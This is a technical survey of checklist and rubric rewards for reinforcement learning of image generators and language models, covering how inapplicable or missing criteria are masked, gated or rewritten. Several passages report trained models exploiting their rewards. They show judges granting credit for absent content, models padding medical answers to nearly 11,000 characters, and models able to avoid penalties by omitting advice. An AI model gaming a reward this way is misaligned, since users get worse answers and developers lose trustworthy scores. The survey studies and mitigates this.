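A checklist's structure can determine how omissions are treated. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) developed such checklists in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* because vision-language models gave contradictory answers when grading images. One model answered that a picture contained no car, then answered that the car was playing soccer. Such contradictions were more common with weaker generators, which left out more of the requested objects.

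Their method uses a language model in three steps:

1. Break the prompt into the smallest claims that someone could check, each covering an object, an attribute of an object, a relation between two objects, or the image as a whole. The name refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired this step.
2. Turn each claim into a yes/no question.
3. Link each question to any others that need a "yes" before it makes sense. "Is there a motorcycle?" is the parent of "Is the motorcycle blue?"

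The links run from parents to children and never loop back, so they form a directed acyclic graph. Three experts judged every link valid on a sample of 30 prompts, and an automatic check of 160 prompts found 99 per cent of links valid.

The prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" might produce five questions: is there a motorcycle, is it blue, are there doors, is their paint chipped, and is the motorcycle by the doors? Two images might both get the doors right, but one shows a red motorcycle in the wrong place and the other has no motorcycle.

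| Treatment of questions whose parent failed | Red motorcycle, wrong place | No motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Drop them | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Ask them anyway, and the judge says "yes" | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Dropping the questions gives a masked mean, which here rewards leaving out the motorcycle, even though the image still loses one point for it. Only the first treatment ranks the images sensibly.

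Cho and colleagues used the first treatment and compared it with the other two. With the best of their three vision-language models, answers matched human answers on 73.8 per cent of questions when a failed parent question forced a "no" on its children, 71.4 per cent when the children were left out, and 65.2 per cent when the model answered everything. An image's total score correlated with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 at between 0.56 and 0.57 under all three treatments, so the choice hardly matters for ranking finished images. It matters more in training, because the generator can learn to produce images that the rule overrates.

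In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues turned this kind of checklist into a training reward. A question can have several parents, and it scores zero if any of them failed. A typical training prompt has about seven questions with no parent. In the later system that combines preference and rubric rewards, the judge works through the graph level by level. If a question's parent has failed, the software scores the question "no" without asking the judge.

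The judge can also answer "irrelevant" when a question does not apply to the image or nobody could settle it by looking at the image. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, this answer scores zero and the question stays in the divisor, so "irrelevant" lowers the reward as much as "no" does. An answer that the software cannot parse is treated the same way. In the later paper, the judge has the same three options and the reward is the share of questions answered "yes", which implies the same rule. The *Arena-T2I Hard* software masks a question only for technical failures, when the judge gives no usable reply for that image after repeated attempts.

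Scoring "irrelevant" as zero is reasonable because every question comes from the prompt. If the user asked for red shoes and the image cuts off at the knees, the generator made the question unanswerable. The same rule would be harmful with a fixed list like VisionReward's, which includes questions about hands even though many prompts don't require them. It can also fail when the language model writes a bad question, such as whether an image has 8K resolution. If the judge answers "irrelevant" for every image in the group, the zeros cancel out when the images are compared, but if its answers vary, they add noise. The problem is probably small in this system, since a human annotator marked only 37 of 1,810 questions irrelevant.

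Mistakes about parent questions affect the score more. In an average training prompt, the question with the most children has about six, so one wrong "no" about the main subject can remove a third of the available score. In an example from *Arena-T2I Hard*, the same judge model graded the same picture of the god Vishnu twice, first with a separate call for each question and then with all 33 questions together. It detected a peepal tree the first time but not the second, which also removed the "yes" answers about the tree's green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it.

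Even so, using the links helped. Ban and colleagues trained a second generator with the same questions but had the judge answer each one independently. It won 45.8 per cent of comparisons with the generator trained on the linked checklist. With 1,000 test prompts, chance in the choice of prompts could move that figure by about three points, so the evidence for using the links over ignoring them is fairly convincing but not overwhelming. Ban and colleagues did not train a version that drops the children of failed parents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a masked mean would do.

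### Credit for missing content

The motorcycle example depended on the judge answering "yes" to a question about something absent. Language models also make this error when judging text, where it can affect any criterion, including those with no parent question to catch it.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the judge gives a criterion a high score although the response contains none of the information or action the criterion requires. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

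They measure the problem with a formula close to the masked sum. Let sₖ be the judge's verdict on criterion k, either 0 or 1, and let eₖ be 1 if the response completely omits what the criterion requires. The share of the reward that comes from vacuous credit is

v = Σ eₖ wₖ sₖ / P

where P is the total credit available. Subtracting v from the reward is the same as applying a mask of 1 − eₖ while leaving the divisor unchanged. A zero in this mask means that the response did not earn the credit, so the model gets no relief for the omission.

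To test how far awards depend on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each. In one, it removed everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements, and in the other it did the reverse. The judges then scored the copies.

| Judge | Awards that survived deletion of the required content | Awards that survived deletion of generic statements |
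|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content made a difference of only 11 points compared with removing filler. These figures don't measure the rate of vacuous credit in ordinary training, where most responses have not had their useful content cut out, and they depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 made the cuts. But a judge that attended to the required content would have withdrawn most of the awards.

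Wrongly giving a response credit on one criterion can reverse the direction of training for that response. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first reward includes 0.2 for a question the response never asked. The first response's advantage is +0.45, so training makes it more probable. Correcting its reward to 0.4 changes the advantage to −0.82, so training makes it less probable. Fan and Yoon point out that such reversals can happen but do not report how often they do.

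Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its training reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed. Vacuous credit persisted throughout training, but the falling scores may have had other causes too.

Their remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content at all, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. A response that gives the wrong sample size for a study contains the required kind of information but fails on satisfaction. A vague response that sounds satisfactory should fail on content. Taking the minimum is safe here because all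 three checks apply whenever the criterion does.

The full method also has a small language model try to answer factual questions using only the response, as a second check on its content. The system periodically raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails most often, and it rewrites unclear criteria. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which a vague remark is less likely to satisfy.

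Training also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one fact differs, such as a patient's age. A label on each criterion records whether the change alters it, makes it apply or makes it inapplicable. Responses to both prompts then form a single group of 16 for calculating advantages. This brings back the problem of comparing prompts, because if one version's rubric is easier to satisfy, its responses get higher advantages even when they are no better.

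The next table compares the method with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three other GRPO variants. PubMedQA asks questions about medical research abstracts, and HealthBench-Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Best other variant | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
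| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench-Hard | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

The gains over GRPO are large, up to 20.4 points, but most of them disappear against the best other variant. On PubMedQA's 500 test questions, the lead for Qwen3-8B is one question.

The evidence checks account for only part of the improvement. Removing them from the 4-billion-parameter models lowered scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on a test about dental X-rays. Keeping the checks but freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered the scores by 3.17 and 4.40 points, which put both below ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon trained each version once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. These runs provide no evidence that the checks are enough on their own when the rubric is loosely worded.

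### Credit without its prerequisite

A criterion can also add undeserved credit when the judge scores it correctly. A legal answer might correctly cite a statute to support a conclusion that rests on the wrong facts. A judge that looks only at the citation should approve it, but the rubric's author may have meant the citation to count only if the facts were right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem false credit propagation, meaning that a criterion keeps its credit even though its prerequisite failed.

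Penalties can also be applied where they aren't relevant. A rubric may subtract points for leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty, but this penalty makes sense only if the response gives clinical advice. As with hand anatomy, whether the criterion is relevant depends on what the model produced.

Lv and colleagues draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. A language model builds it in advance from the request and the criteria, without seeing any responses. A HealthBench rubric has about 11 criteria and 11 links on average. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of a criterion's score that remains if its parent certainly fails:

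- A weak prerequisite has λ = 0.6, because the criterion still has some value without it.
- A strong prerequisite has λ = 0.2.
- An activation link has λ = 0, because the criterion applies only when its parent holds.

The judge gives each criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the criterion's description is true of the response. The software then works from parents to children and calculates an adjusted score:

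qᵢ = pᵢ × Π ( qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) λⱼᵢ )

Π means "multiply over all parents j". A parent that is certain to hold has a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the sum of the positive weights. The method, called GEAR, takes about 4 milliseconds per response to calculate the reward after the judge has finished.

Suppose a criterion scores 0.9 and its only parent scores 0.3. A flat sum, which ignores the links, counts the full 0.9. GEAR counts 0.65 if the link is a weak prerequisite, 0.40 if it is a strong prerequisite, and 0.27 if it is an activation link. Hard gating, which removes the criterion whenever the parent fails, counts 0. GEAR is thus a soft mask that the software sets from the output.

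The experiments trained two language models with GRPO, varying only how the criteria's scores were combined into a reward. The tests covered medical conversations (HealthBench), long-form writing (WritingBench) and legal case analysis (PLawBench). The final scores came from a larger judge than the one used in training, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model and rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench |
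|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, flat sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flat sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

GEAR beat the flat sum by 5.5 to 8.4 points. The gains were similar when Lv and colleagues used each benchmark's own scoring procedure, and people preferred GEAR's responses in 72.9 per cent of blind comparisons, excluding ties. The choice of links also matters. When the links were rewired at random, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly worse than with no links.

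Hard gating did worse than the flat sum in every comparison, whereas in *Arena-T2I Hard* a similar gate improved image generation. The kind of dependency probably explains the difference. A motorcycle can be blue only if the image contains one, and a judge can usually see whether it does. But a legal citation may keep some of its value without the right facts, and a small judge model will often misjudge the parent criterion. A human check of 180 dependency links found that 91.7 per cent were valid, and 87.3 per cent of the valid ones had the right type. Under a hard gate, each remaining error causes a complete loss of credit.

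GEAR also discards legitimate credit. On human-labelled cases, it kept 65 per cent of this credit, compared with 23 per cent for hard gating. In a larger automatic test, it kept only 27 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for hard gating. Long chains of links may contribute, because a reduction in a parent's score also reduces its children's scores. Increasing the suppression beyond the default removed more false credit but lowered benchmark scores.

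A developer can get part of the benefit without a graph by writing each condition into the criterion itself, for example "cites the correct statute, and the facts it relies on are right". Lv and colleagues tested this with the same dependencies and a flat sum. The average over both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3.

Neither approach removes the incentive to avoid difficult content. GEAR keeps the divisor fixed, so the model loses credit when a positive criterion is suppressed, just as it would for failing that criterion, but loses nothing when a penalty is suppressed. For example, if the penalty for a missing warning applies only when the response gives clinical advice, a model can avoid the penalty by giving no advice. Basing the condition on the request instead, such as whether the user asked for advice, prevents this. If the condition has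 to depend on the response, the rubric needs another criterion that rewards giving the advice by more than the penalty avoided.

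## Writing criteria for each prompt instead of masking a fixed list

Masking removes the criteria on a fixed list that do not fit a prompt. A developer can instead have a language model read each prompt and write a new list for it, which in principle needs no mask. For a prompt that asks to erase a vase from a table, the list would include questions about whether the vase is gone and the table top is repaired, but none about a description the user never gave.

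### How RubricRL writes and scores a rubric

*RubricRL* applies this idea to text-to-image generation, using OpenAI's o4-mini both to write the rubrics and to judge the images. There are four steps:

1. Propose. The model sees the user's prompt but no images. Its instructions list eight kinds of criteria: text in the image, object counts, attributes, actions, positions, scene coherence, aesthetic quality and style. It should use a kind only if it is relevant, so a prompt that says nothing about text should get no criterion about text. Each query returns up to ten criteria, and the software repeats the query with the kinds in a different order.
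2. Select. The model picks the ten most important criteria from the pool. Six or seven places go to matching the prompt and the rest to general visual quality.
3. Judge. For each image, the model receives the prompt and one criterion at a time, and answers 1 or 0.
4. Average. The reward is the share of the ten criteria that the image meets.

One example prompt describes a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater. The rubric includes checks for exactly one cat, exactly one dog and the right stripes. Every image for the prompt is scored on the same ten criteria, so images in a group never have different masks. The paper also describes a weighting that adapts to the prompt, but its formula weights all ten criteria equally, so only the choice of criteria changes with the prompt.

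The team trained four generators with this reward and with six fixed ones, keeping the other training settings the same. Four of the fixed rewards each come from a single reward model, such as CLIPScore or HPSv2. The other two, AR-GRPO and X-Omni, combine several scores with fixed weights. DPG-Bench, the second test in the table, measures how well images match the objects, attributes and relations in a prompt.

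| Generator | Test | Before training | Best fixed reward | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) | GenEval | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | GenEval | 52.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Image | GenEval | 84.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | GenEval | 81.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 |
| Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) | DPG-Bench | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | DPG-Bench | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
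| Qwen-Image | DPG-Bench | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | DPG-Bench | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

RubricRL beat the best fixed reward by 2.9 to 5.6 points on GenEval, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points on DPG-Bench. The instructions for selecting criteria may explain part of the difference, because they name GenEval and prioritize the qualities it measures.

Much of the gain also depends on a strong judge. When a 32-billion-parameter open model graded the images instead of o4-mini, Phi3 reached 81.2 on GenEval, barely above the best fixed reward. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, it reached 79.1. None of the six baselines combines a fixed checklist with a mask and the same judge, so the experiment does not show whether writing criteria for each prompt works better than masking a fixed list.

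### Language models and image editing

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions. The rubric writer receives each question with a reference answer. It writes an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge checks each criterion separately and the software takes a weighted average. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

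The team also tested a fixed list of four criteria: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful. This list did worse than the written rubrics because it was too general. Masking would not have helped, since all four criteria apply to almost any question. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the written rubric includes criteria for using the right formula and giving a safe dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. A rubric writer can add criteria like these that no general list would contain, which masking cannot do because it only removes criteria.

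The reference answers contributed a lot. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

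A rubric written from the question alone was hardly better than showing the judge a reference answer. This matters for image generation because prompts usually have no reference image.

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models at Alibaba for image generation and editing. Each model receives the request and two candidate images. It writes three to five weighted criteria, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means, scores both images and chooses the one with the higher weighted total. For editing, typical criteria include "Object Removal", "Background Reconstruction" and "Content Preservation", which would suit the vase request.

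On MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences, the 9-billion-parameter editing model chose the preferred image 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the best earlier editing reward model tested. For image generation, the figures were 72.0 and 69.2 per cent. The rubrics themselves seem to help. Kan and colleagues also trained the same base models on the same image pairs using only the preference labels. In 11 of 12 comparisons, these models were 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than those given the equivalent training with rubrics.

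These figures measure how well the models judge images. Kan and colleagues did not use the models to train a generator. Doing so could reintroduce a problem with masks that depend on the output, because the model writes its rubric after seeing both images and so may judge different pairs from the same prompt by different criteria.

The criteria also depend on which model writes them. Kan and colleagues had Gemini, Claude and GPT models write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, and on average two models' criteria overlapped by only about half. The criteria that differed were not necessarily wrong, since different criteria can support the same preference. But a generator trained on one model's rubrics might learn somewhat different priorities from one trained on another's.

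### Inapplicable criteria return as writing errors

A model that writes criteria can write ones that do not apply. In RubricRL, ten people checked 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. They judged 98.1 per cent consistent with the prompt and found an invented constraint in 0.95 per cent. If errors occur independently, about 17 per cent of ten-criterion rubrics contain at least one inconsistent criterion, and about 9 per cent contain an invented constraint.

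The judge in RubricRL must score each criterion 1 or 0 and cannot answer "does not apply". If a prompt has nine valid criteria and an invented tenth, and its images tie on the valid nine, what the generator learns from that group depends entirely on the scores for the invented one.

Some criteria are relevant but too strict. In the soccer example, the rubric requires the cat's fur to be "solid white without stray colors or markings". A white cat with one grey ear would fail, although many users would accept it. Requiring exactly ten criteria may encourage overly strict ones when a prompt gives little detail. Phi3's GenEval score rose from 78.7 with four criteria to 84.7 with ten, then fell to 84.3 with twelve. The paper suggests that larger rubrics may include redundant or weakly relevant criteria, though a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence.

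Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, catalogue nine rubric faults, two of which cover most inapplicable criteria:

- A misaligned criterion grades the wrong objective or assumes something the prompt does not state, such as the country whose laws apply.
- A rigid criterion requires more than the prompt asks for, such as one particular software library when several would work.

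An extreme example is a rubric that scores a haiku about winter on its academic citations and reference list.

To measure the damage, Aich and colleagues had a language model corrupt half the criteria in each of 60 expert-written rubrics, using one type of fault at a time. Another model then simulated five experts voting on whether each criterion was essential. A criterion's score runs from −1, if none of the five considers it essential, to 1, if all of them do.

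| Fault added to half the criteria | Change in average score, professional tasks | Change in average score, command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | −0.87 | −0.42 |
| Misaligned | −0.65 | −0.45 |

Only half the criteria changed, so a drop of 0.87 in the average means the corrupted criteria lost about 1.7 points each, out of a possible 2. The faults were deliberate, so these figures show how badly a fault damages a rubric but not how often rubric writers make it. Aich and colleagues did not train models on the faulty rubrics. They did measure how often one fault occurred in the original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 they could score, criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential tended to have higher weights.

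Asking a model to find the faults is unreliable. Claude Opus identified every misaligned rubric, but two-thirds of the rubrics it labelled misaligned were not, and it labelled only 18 per cent of the sound rubrics as sound, so a developer who removed everything it flagged would lose many good criteria. A simple classifier based on 17 measurements named the fault correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for Claude. However, the classifier could compare each faulty rubric with its original, which a developer would not normally have.

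### Testing a criterion with edited answers

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests a criterion by checking whether meeting it improves an answer. The system starts with an empty rubric and proposes one change at a time, usually a new criterion. It then makes two comparisons.

For the first, a model writes an answer that meets the new criterion, then makes the smallest edit that causes the answer to fail it. A judge compares the two versions. This comparison can favour an unnecessary criterion, because the edit may damage the answer in other ways.

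In their example, a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. The rubric already requires the answer 29, and the proposed criterion is "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." One answer factorises 21 and 27, then shows that 29 is prime. The other is the same answer with those steps removed, which leaves only the letter of the correct option. The judge prefers the full answer because the short one gives no justification, so the criterion appears useful.

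The second comparison starts with the best answer a model can write without meeting the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". The model then edits this answer to use two steps. The judge finds both versions equally good, so the system rejects the criterion. It accepts a criterion only when meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons.

The same test should reject the text alignment criterion for an erasure. If a vase has been cleanly erased from an image, adding an object to match the stock instruction would make the result worse. However, Yang and colleagues tested only text, and changing one aspect of an image without affecting the rest may be harder than editing a sentence.

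Comparing answers is also a better way to identify the stronger rubric than comparing the rubrics directly. The team added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to choose the better rubric. Its accuracy was 72, 40 and 38 per cent when it read the rubrics, and 84, 91 and 73 per cent when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

The next table shows how often the resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score, averaged over nine test sets.

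| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written in one attempt | 71.1% |
| Best earlier method | 76.0% |
| First comparison only | 76.1% |
| Second comparison only | 77.3% |
| Both comparisons | 79.2% |

Better rubrics also produced slightly better models. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests. Training raised its score to 54.1 with rubrics written in one attempt, 57.4 with the best earlier method and 58.6 with the tested rubrics. On another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, the same model scored 71.7 with the best earlier method and 71.6 with the tested rubrics.

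### The case for keeping some criteria fixed

Rubrics written for each prompt tend to list what an answer should include and may not cover what it should leave out, such as pages of unrequested advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the consequences by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a rubric for each prompt and a weighted sum as the reward.

The model's score on HealthBench's own detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for appropriateness, which a judge measured using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both physician criteria, one of which is that advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

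The reward encouraged this. In tests on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, which resembles the vacuous credit described earlier. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Neither effect was clearly larger than that of harmless rephrasing, which changed the reward by about one point.

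Adding one criterion on scope and appropriateness to every checklist raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, recovering 29 per cent of the loss. An answer to any medical question can be too broad or miss the point, so this criterion never needs a mask. It probably helped because it penalised unrequested material, which the original criteria did not.

However, many of the judge's "unmet" verdicts on this criterion were unwarranted. Whether an answer has the right scope is a matter of judgement, and a general criterion gives the judge little to check against. Wrong verdicts do not necessarily cancel the benefit, because a verdict affects group-relative training only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. The improvement shows that the criterion helped on balance despite these errors. Pressure towards shorter answers is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because cutting answers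 by 42 per cent in a separate test left appropriateness unchanged.

Grouping the criteria helped slightly more. The paper's own method rewrites each checklist as two to five groups, and an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness rose to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

A fixed criterion also lets developers compare the judge's verdicts with human ones and improve the wording once for all prompts. Many systems therefore mix fixed and prompt-specific criteria. RubricRL reserves places for criteria on realism and scene consistency if the pool contains them, and Ban and colleagues combine a general preference score with questions written for each prompt.

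### The cost of writing, checking and labelling

Labeling which criteria apply takes one language model call per prompt, before training begins. Writing a rubric takes one call in the simplest case and several in RubricRL. Checking the criteria takes more compute, because the judge assesses every new output. The table assumes 16 outputs per prompt. Its first row describes a hypothetical system, and the others use the papers' settings.

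| Method | Model calls to prepare each prompt | Judgements each time the prompt is used |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a fixed list of three criteria | 1 | At most 48 |
| RubricRL, ten criteria | Several | 160 |
| Rubrics as Rewards, explicit | 1 | About 120 |
| Rubrics as Rewards, implicit | 1 | 16 |

RubricRL trained its language-model-based generators on 11,000 examples for three passes, which implies about 5.3 million judgements per run. Labelling which criteria apply to the same examples would take 11,000 calls. That count leaves out scoring the outputs, which would still be necessary, but a mask reduces the number of scores while a detailed rubric increases it. Small reward models can also score a fixed list, whereas RubricRL lost most of its advantage without a strong judge.

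The implicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards* avoids most of this computation by giving the judge the whole rubric at once. But developers no longer get a separate score for each criterion, so inapplicable criteria are harder to find.

Testing criteria adds to the computation needed to prepare a rubric. With five criteria already in the rubric, one round of *Rubrics on Trial* needs at least 31 model calls if each check is a separate call: one to propose a criterion, four to write and edit answers, 24 to check them and two to compare them. The system runs for up to ten rounds per prompt, and the computation keeps increasing after accuracy has largely levelled off. Yang and colleagues suggest training a model to write such rubrics directly, which could avoid repeating the tests for every new prompt.

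## Training a reward model when examples lack some criteria

To train a reward model on several criteria, developers need examples rated on those criteria. Few datasets include ratings for every criterion, so developers combine several datasets, and most of the combined examples lack ratings for some criteria.

About 83 per cent of the possible ratings are missing from the training data for ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model for text. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes how the developers combined eight datasets with 19 kinds of rating between them. No example has more than five of the 19. UltraFeedback supplied 240,000 examples with five ratings each, such as honesty and truthfulness, while BeaverTails supplied 30,000 examples with only a safety rating. Merging similar ratings would have filled a few gaps. Two datasets rate helpfulness,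 for instance, but the developers kept those ratings separate because people gave one set and GPT-4 gave the other, following different instructions.

### Why a gap should not count as zero

Filling the gaps with zeros would be simple but harmful. ArmoRM's ratings were all rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a zero for safety would mark an unrated response as unsafe. With zeros filled in, the average safety rating over the whole pool would be only about 0.05, even if every BeaverTails response were safe.

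A reward model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict averages. Suppose a share q of similar examples have a rating for some criterion, and those ratings average μ. If zeros replace the missing ratings, the best prediction is qμ instead of μ.

In the milder case, q is the same for all examples. If a quarter of the images have a text alignment rating, an image that should score 0.8 gets 0.2 and one that should score 0.4 gets 0.1. The images are still ranked correctly, but the difference between their scores has shrunk to a quarter of what it should be, so text alignment loses most of its influence when a developer adds it to other scores.

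Filling missing ratings with zero does more harm if q, the probability that an example has a rating, depends on the output. Suppose 90 per cent of images from an old generator have text alignment ratings, but only 10 per cent of images from a new one do. The reward model then gives 0.1 to a new image that deserves 1, and 0.36 to an old image that deserves 0.4. A generator trained on this reward would learn to imitate the old generator's style, because that style predicts whether an image has a rating. Filling the gaps with the average rating instead avoids the bias towards low scores but still shrinks the differences between scores.

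A masked loss leaves the gaps out of the training error. For one example, it is

L = Σ mₖ (ŝₖ − sₖ)² / Σ mₖ

where sₖ is the rating on criterion k, ŝₖ is the reward model's prediction, and mₖ is 1 if the example has that rating and 0 if it does not. Take the request to replace a vase with a bowl of fruit, where text alignment, visual quality and removal quality all apply. Suppose annotators rated one of the edited pictures on only the last two.

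| | Text alignment | Visual quality | Removal quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Prediction | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Squared error with the gap as zero | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Squared error with a masked loss | – | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

If the missing text alignment rating is replaced with zero, it accounts for 91 per cent of the error, and training would lower the text alignment prediction even if the fruit matched the description perfectly. With the masked loss, this picture has no direct effect on the text alignment score.

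The divisor affects how much each rating counts. Dividing by the number of ratings on the example, as above, gives every example equal weight, so one safety rating from BeaverTails counts as much as all five ratings on an UltraFeedback example together. *UrgentMOS* (2026), which describes a model that scores speech recordings, divides each measure's total by the number of examples in the batch rated on that measure, then averages over the measures that have any ratings. This gives each measure equal weight before any deliberate weighting. In ArmoRM's pool, this method would make a safety rating count about eight times as much as an honesty rating, because there are about one-eighth as many safety ratings. Speech data have gaps because some measures need a clean reference recording and listeners' ratings are expensive to collect. Discarding incomplete examples would lose much of the data.

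A masked loss excludes false ratings but does not fill in the missing ones. ArmoRM's developers trained only a final linear layer to predict the ratings, so the masked loss is equivalent to 19 separate regressions, each fitted only to the examples rated on that criterion. If the criteria share trainable layers, ratings on one criterion can also improve predictions on another.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such sharing to make up for scarce ratings. Its reward model has one output for overall preference, trained on pairs of responses, and other outputs for attributes such as correctness, trained on rated responses. The training error is the sum of the preference error and the attribute error, so an example need not have both kinds of label.

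One test used reward models to choose the best of up to 405 responses, and a larger reward model judged the choices. Combining the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models led to worse choices than using an ordinary preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak. Joint training did better than both approaches. The jointly trained model's preference score alone worked about as well as the average of its preference and attribute scores, which suggests that the attribute ratings helped mainly by improving the shared layers. However, the test used only rated responses that also appeared in the preference data, so it did not cover datasets with no examples in common.

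### A reward model with 19 attributes

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues used a masked loss to train on ArmoRM's pool. Their model produces a list of 19 numbers by the same process that many image generators use to produce pixels. During training, the software adds random noise to an example's ratings, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. The loss is

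L = Σ mₖ (ε̂ₖ − εₖ)² / Σ mₖ

where εₖ is the noise added to attribute k and ε̂ₖ is the network's prediction. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. It does this 32 times, and the spread of the results reflects how far people might disagree.

Here, the unrated places contain zeros as placeholders. The network receives the mask as an input, so it can distinguish a placeholder from a real rating of zero. The loss excludes the network's predictions for the unrated places.

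Making the mask an input raises the question of which mask to supply when the model scores a new response. Wang and colleagues tried two options on RewardBench v2, which mainly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses:

- With a mask of all ones, the network generates all 19 attributes together. This scored 65.6.
- With the masks from training, the network generates the attributes in separate runs, following the combinations that occur in the data. This scored 65.1.

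The first option is simpler and did no worse, even though no training example had a full set of ratings, but it is not clearly better. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with ten random seeds and the same number of steps and samples, the model averaged 65.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Pooling incomplete datasets seems to have helped. A version trained on 284,000 pooled examples with 19 attributes scored 63.9, while one trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback examples with five attributes scored 54.6. The pool also contains a wider variety of prompts, which may explain some of the gain. Neither this comparison nor the test of masks measures how much worse the model would be if training counted zeros as real ratings.

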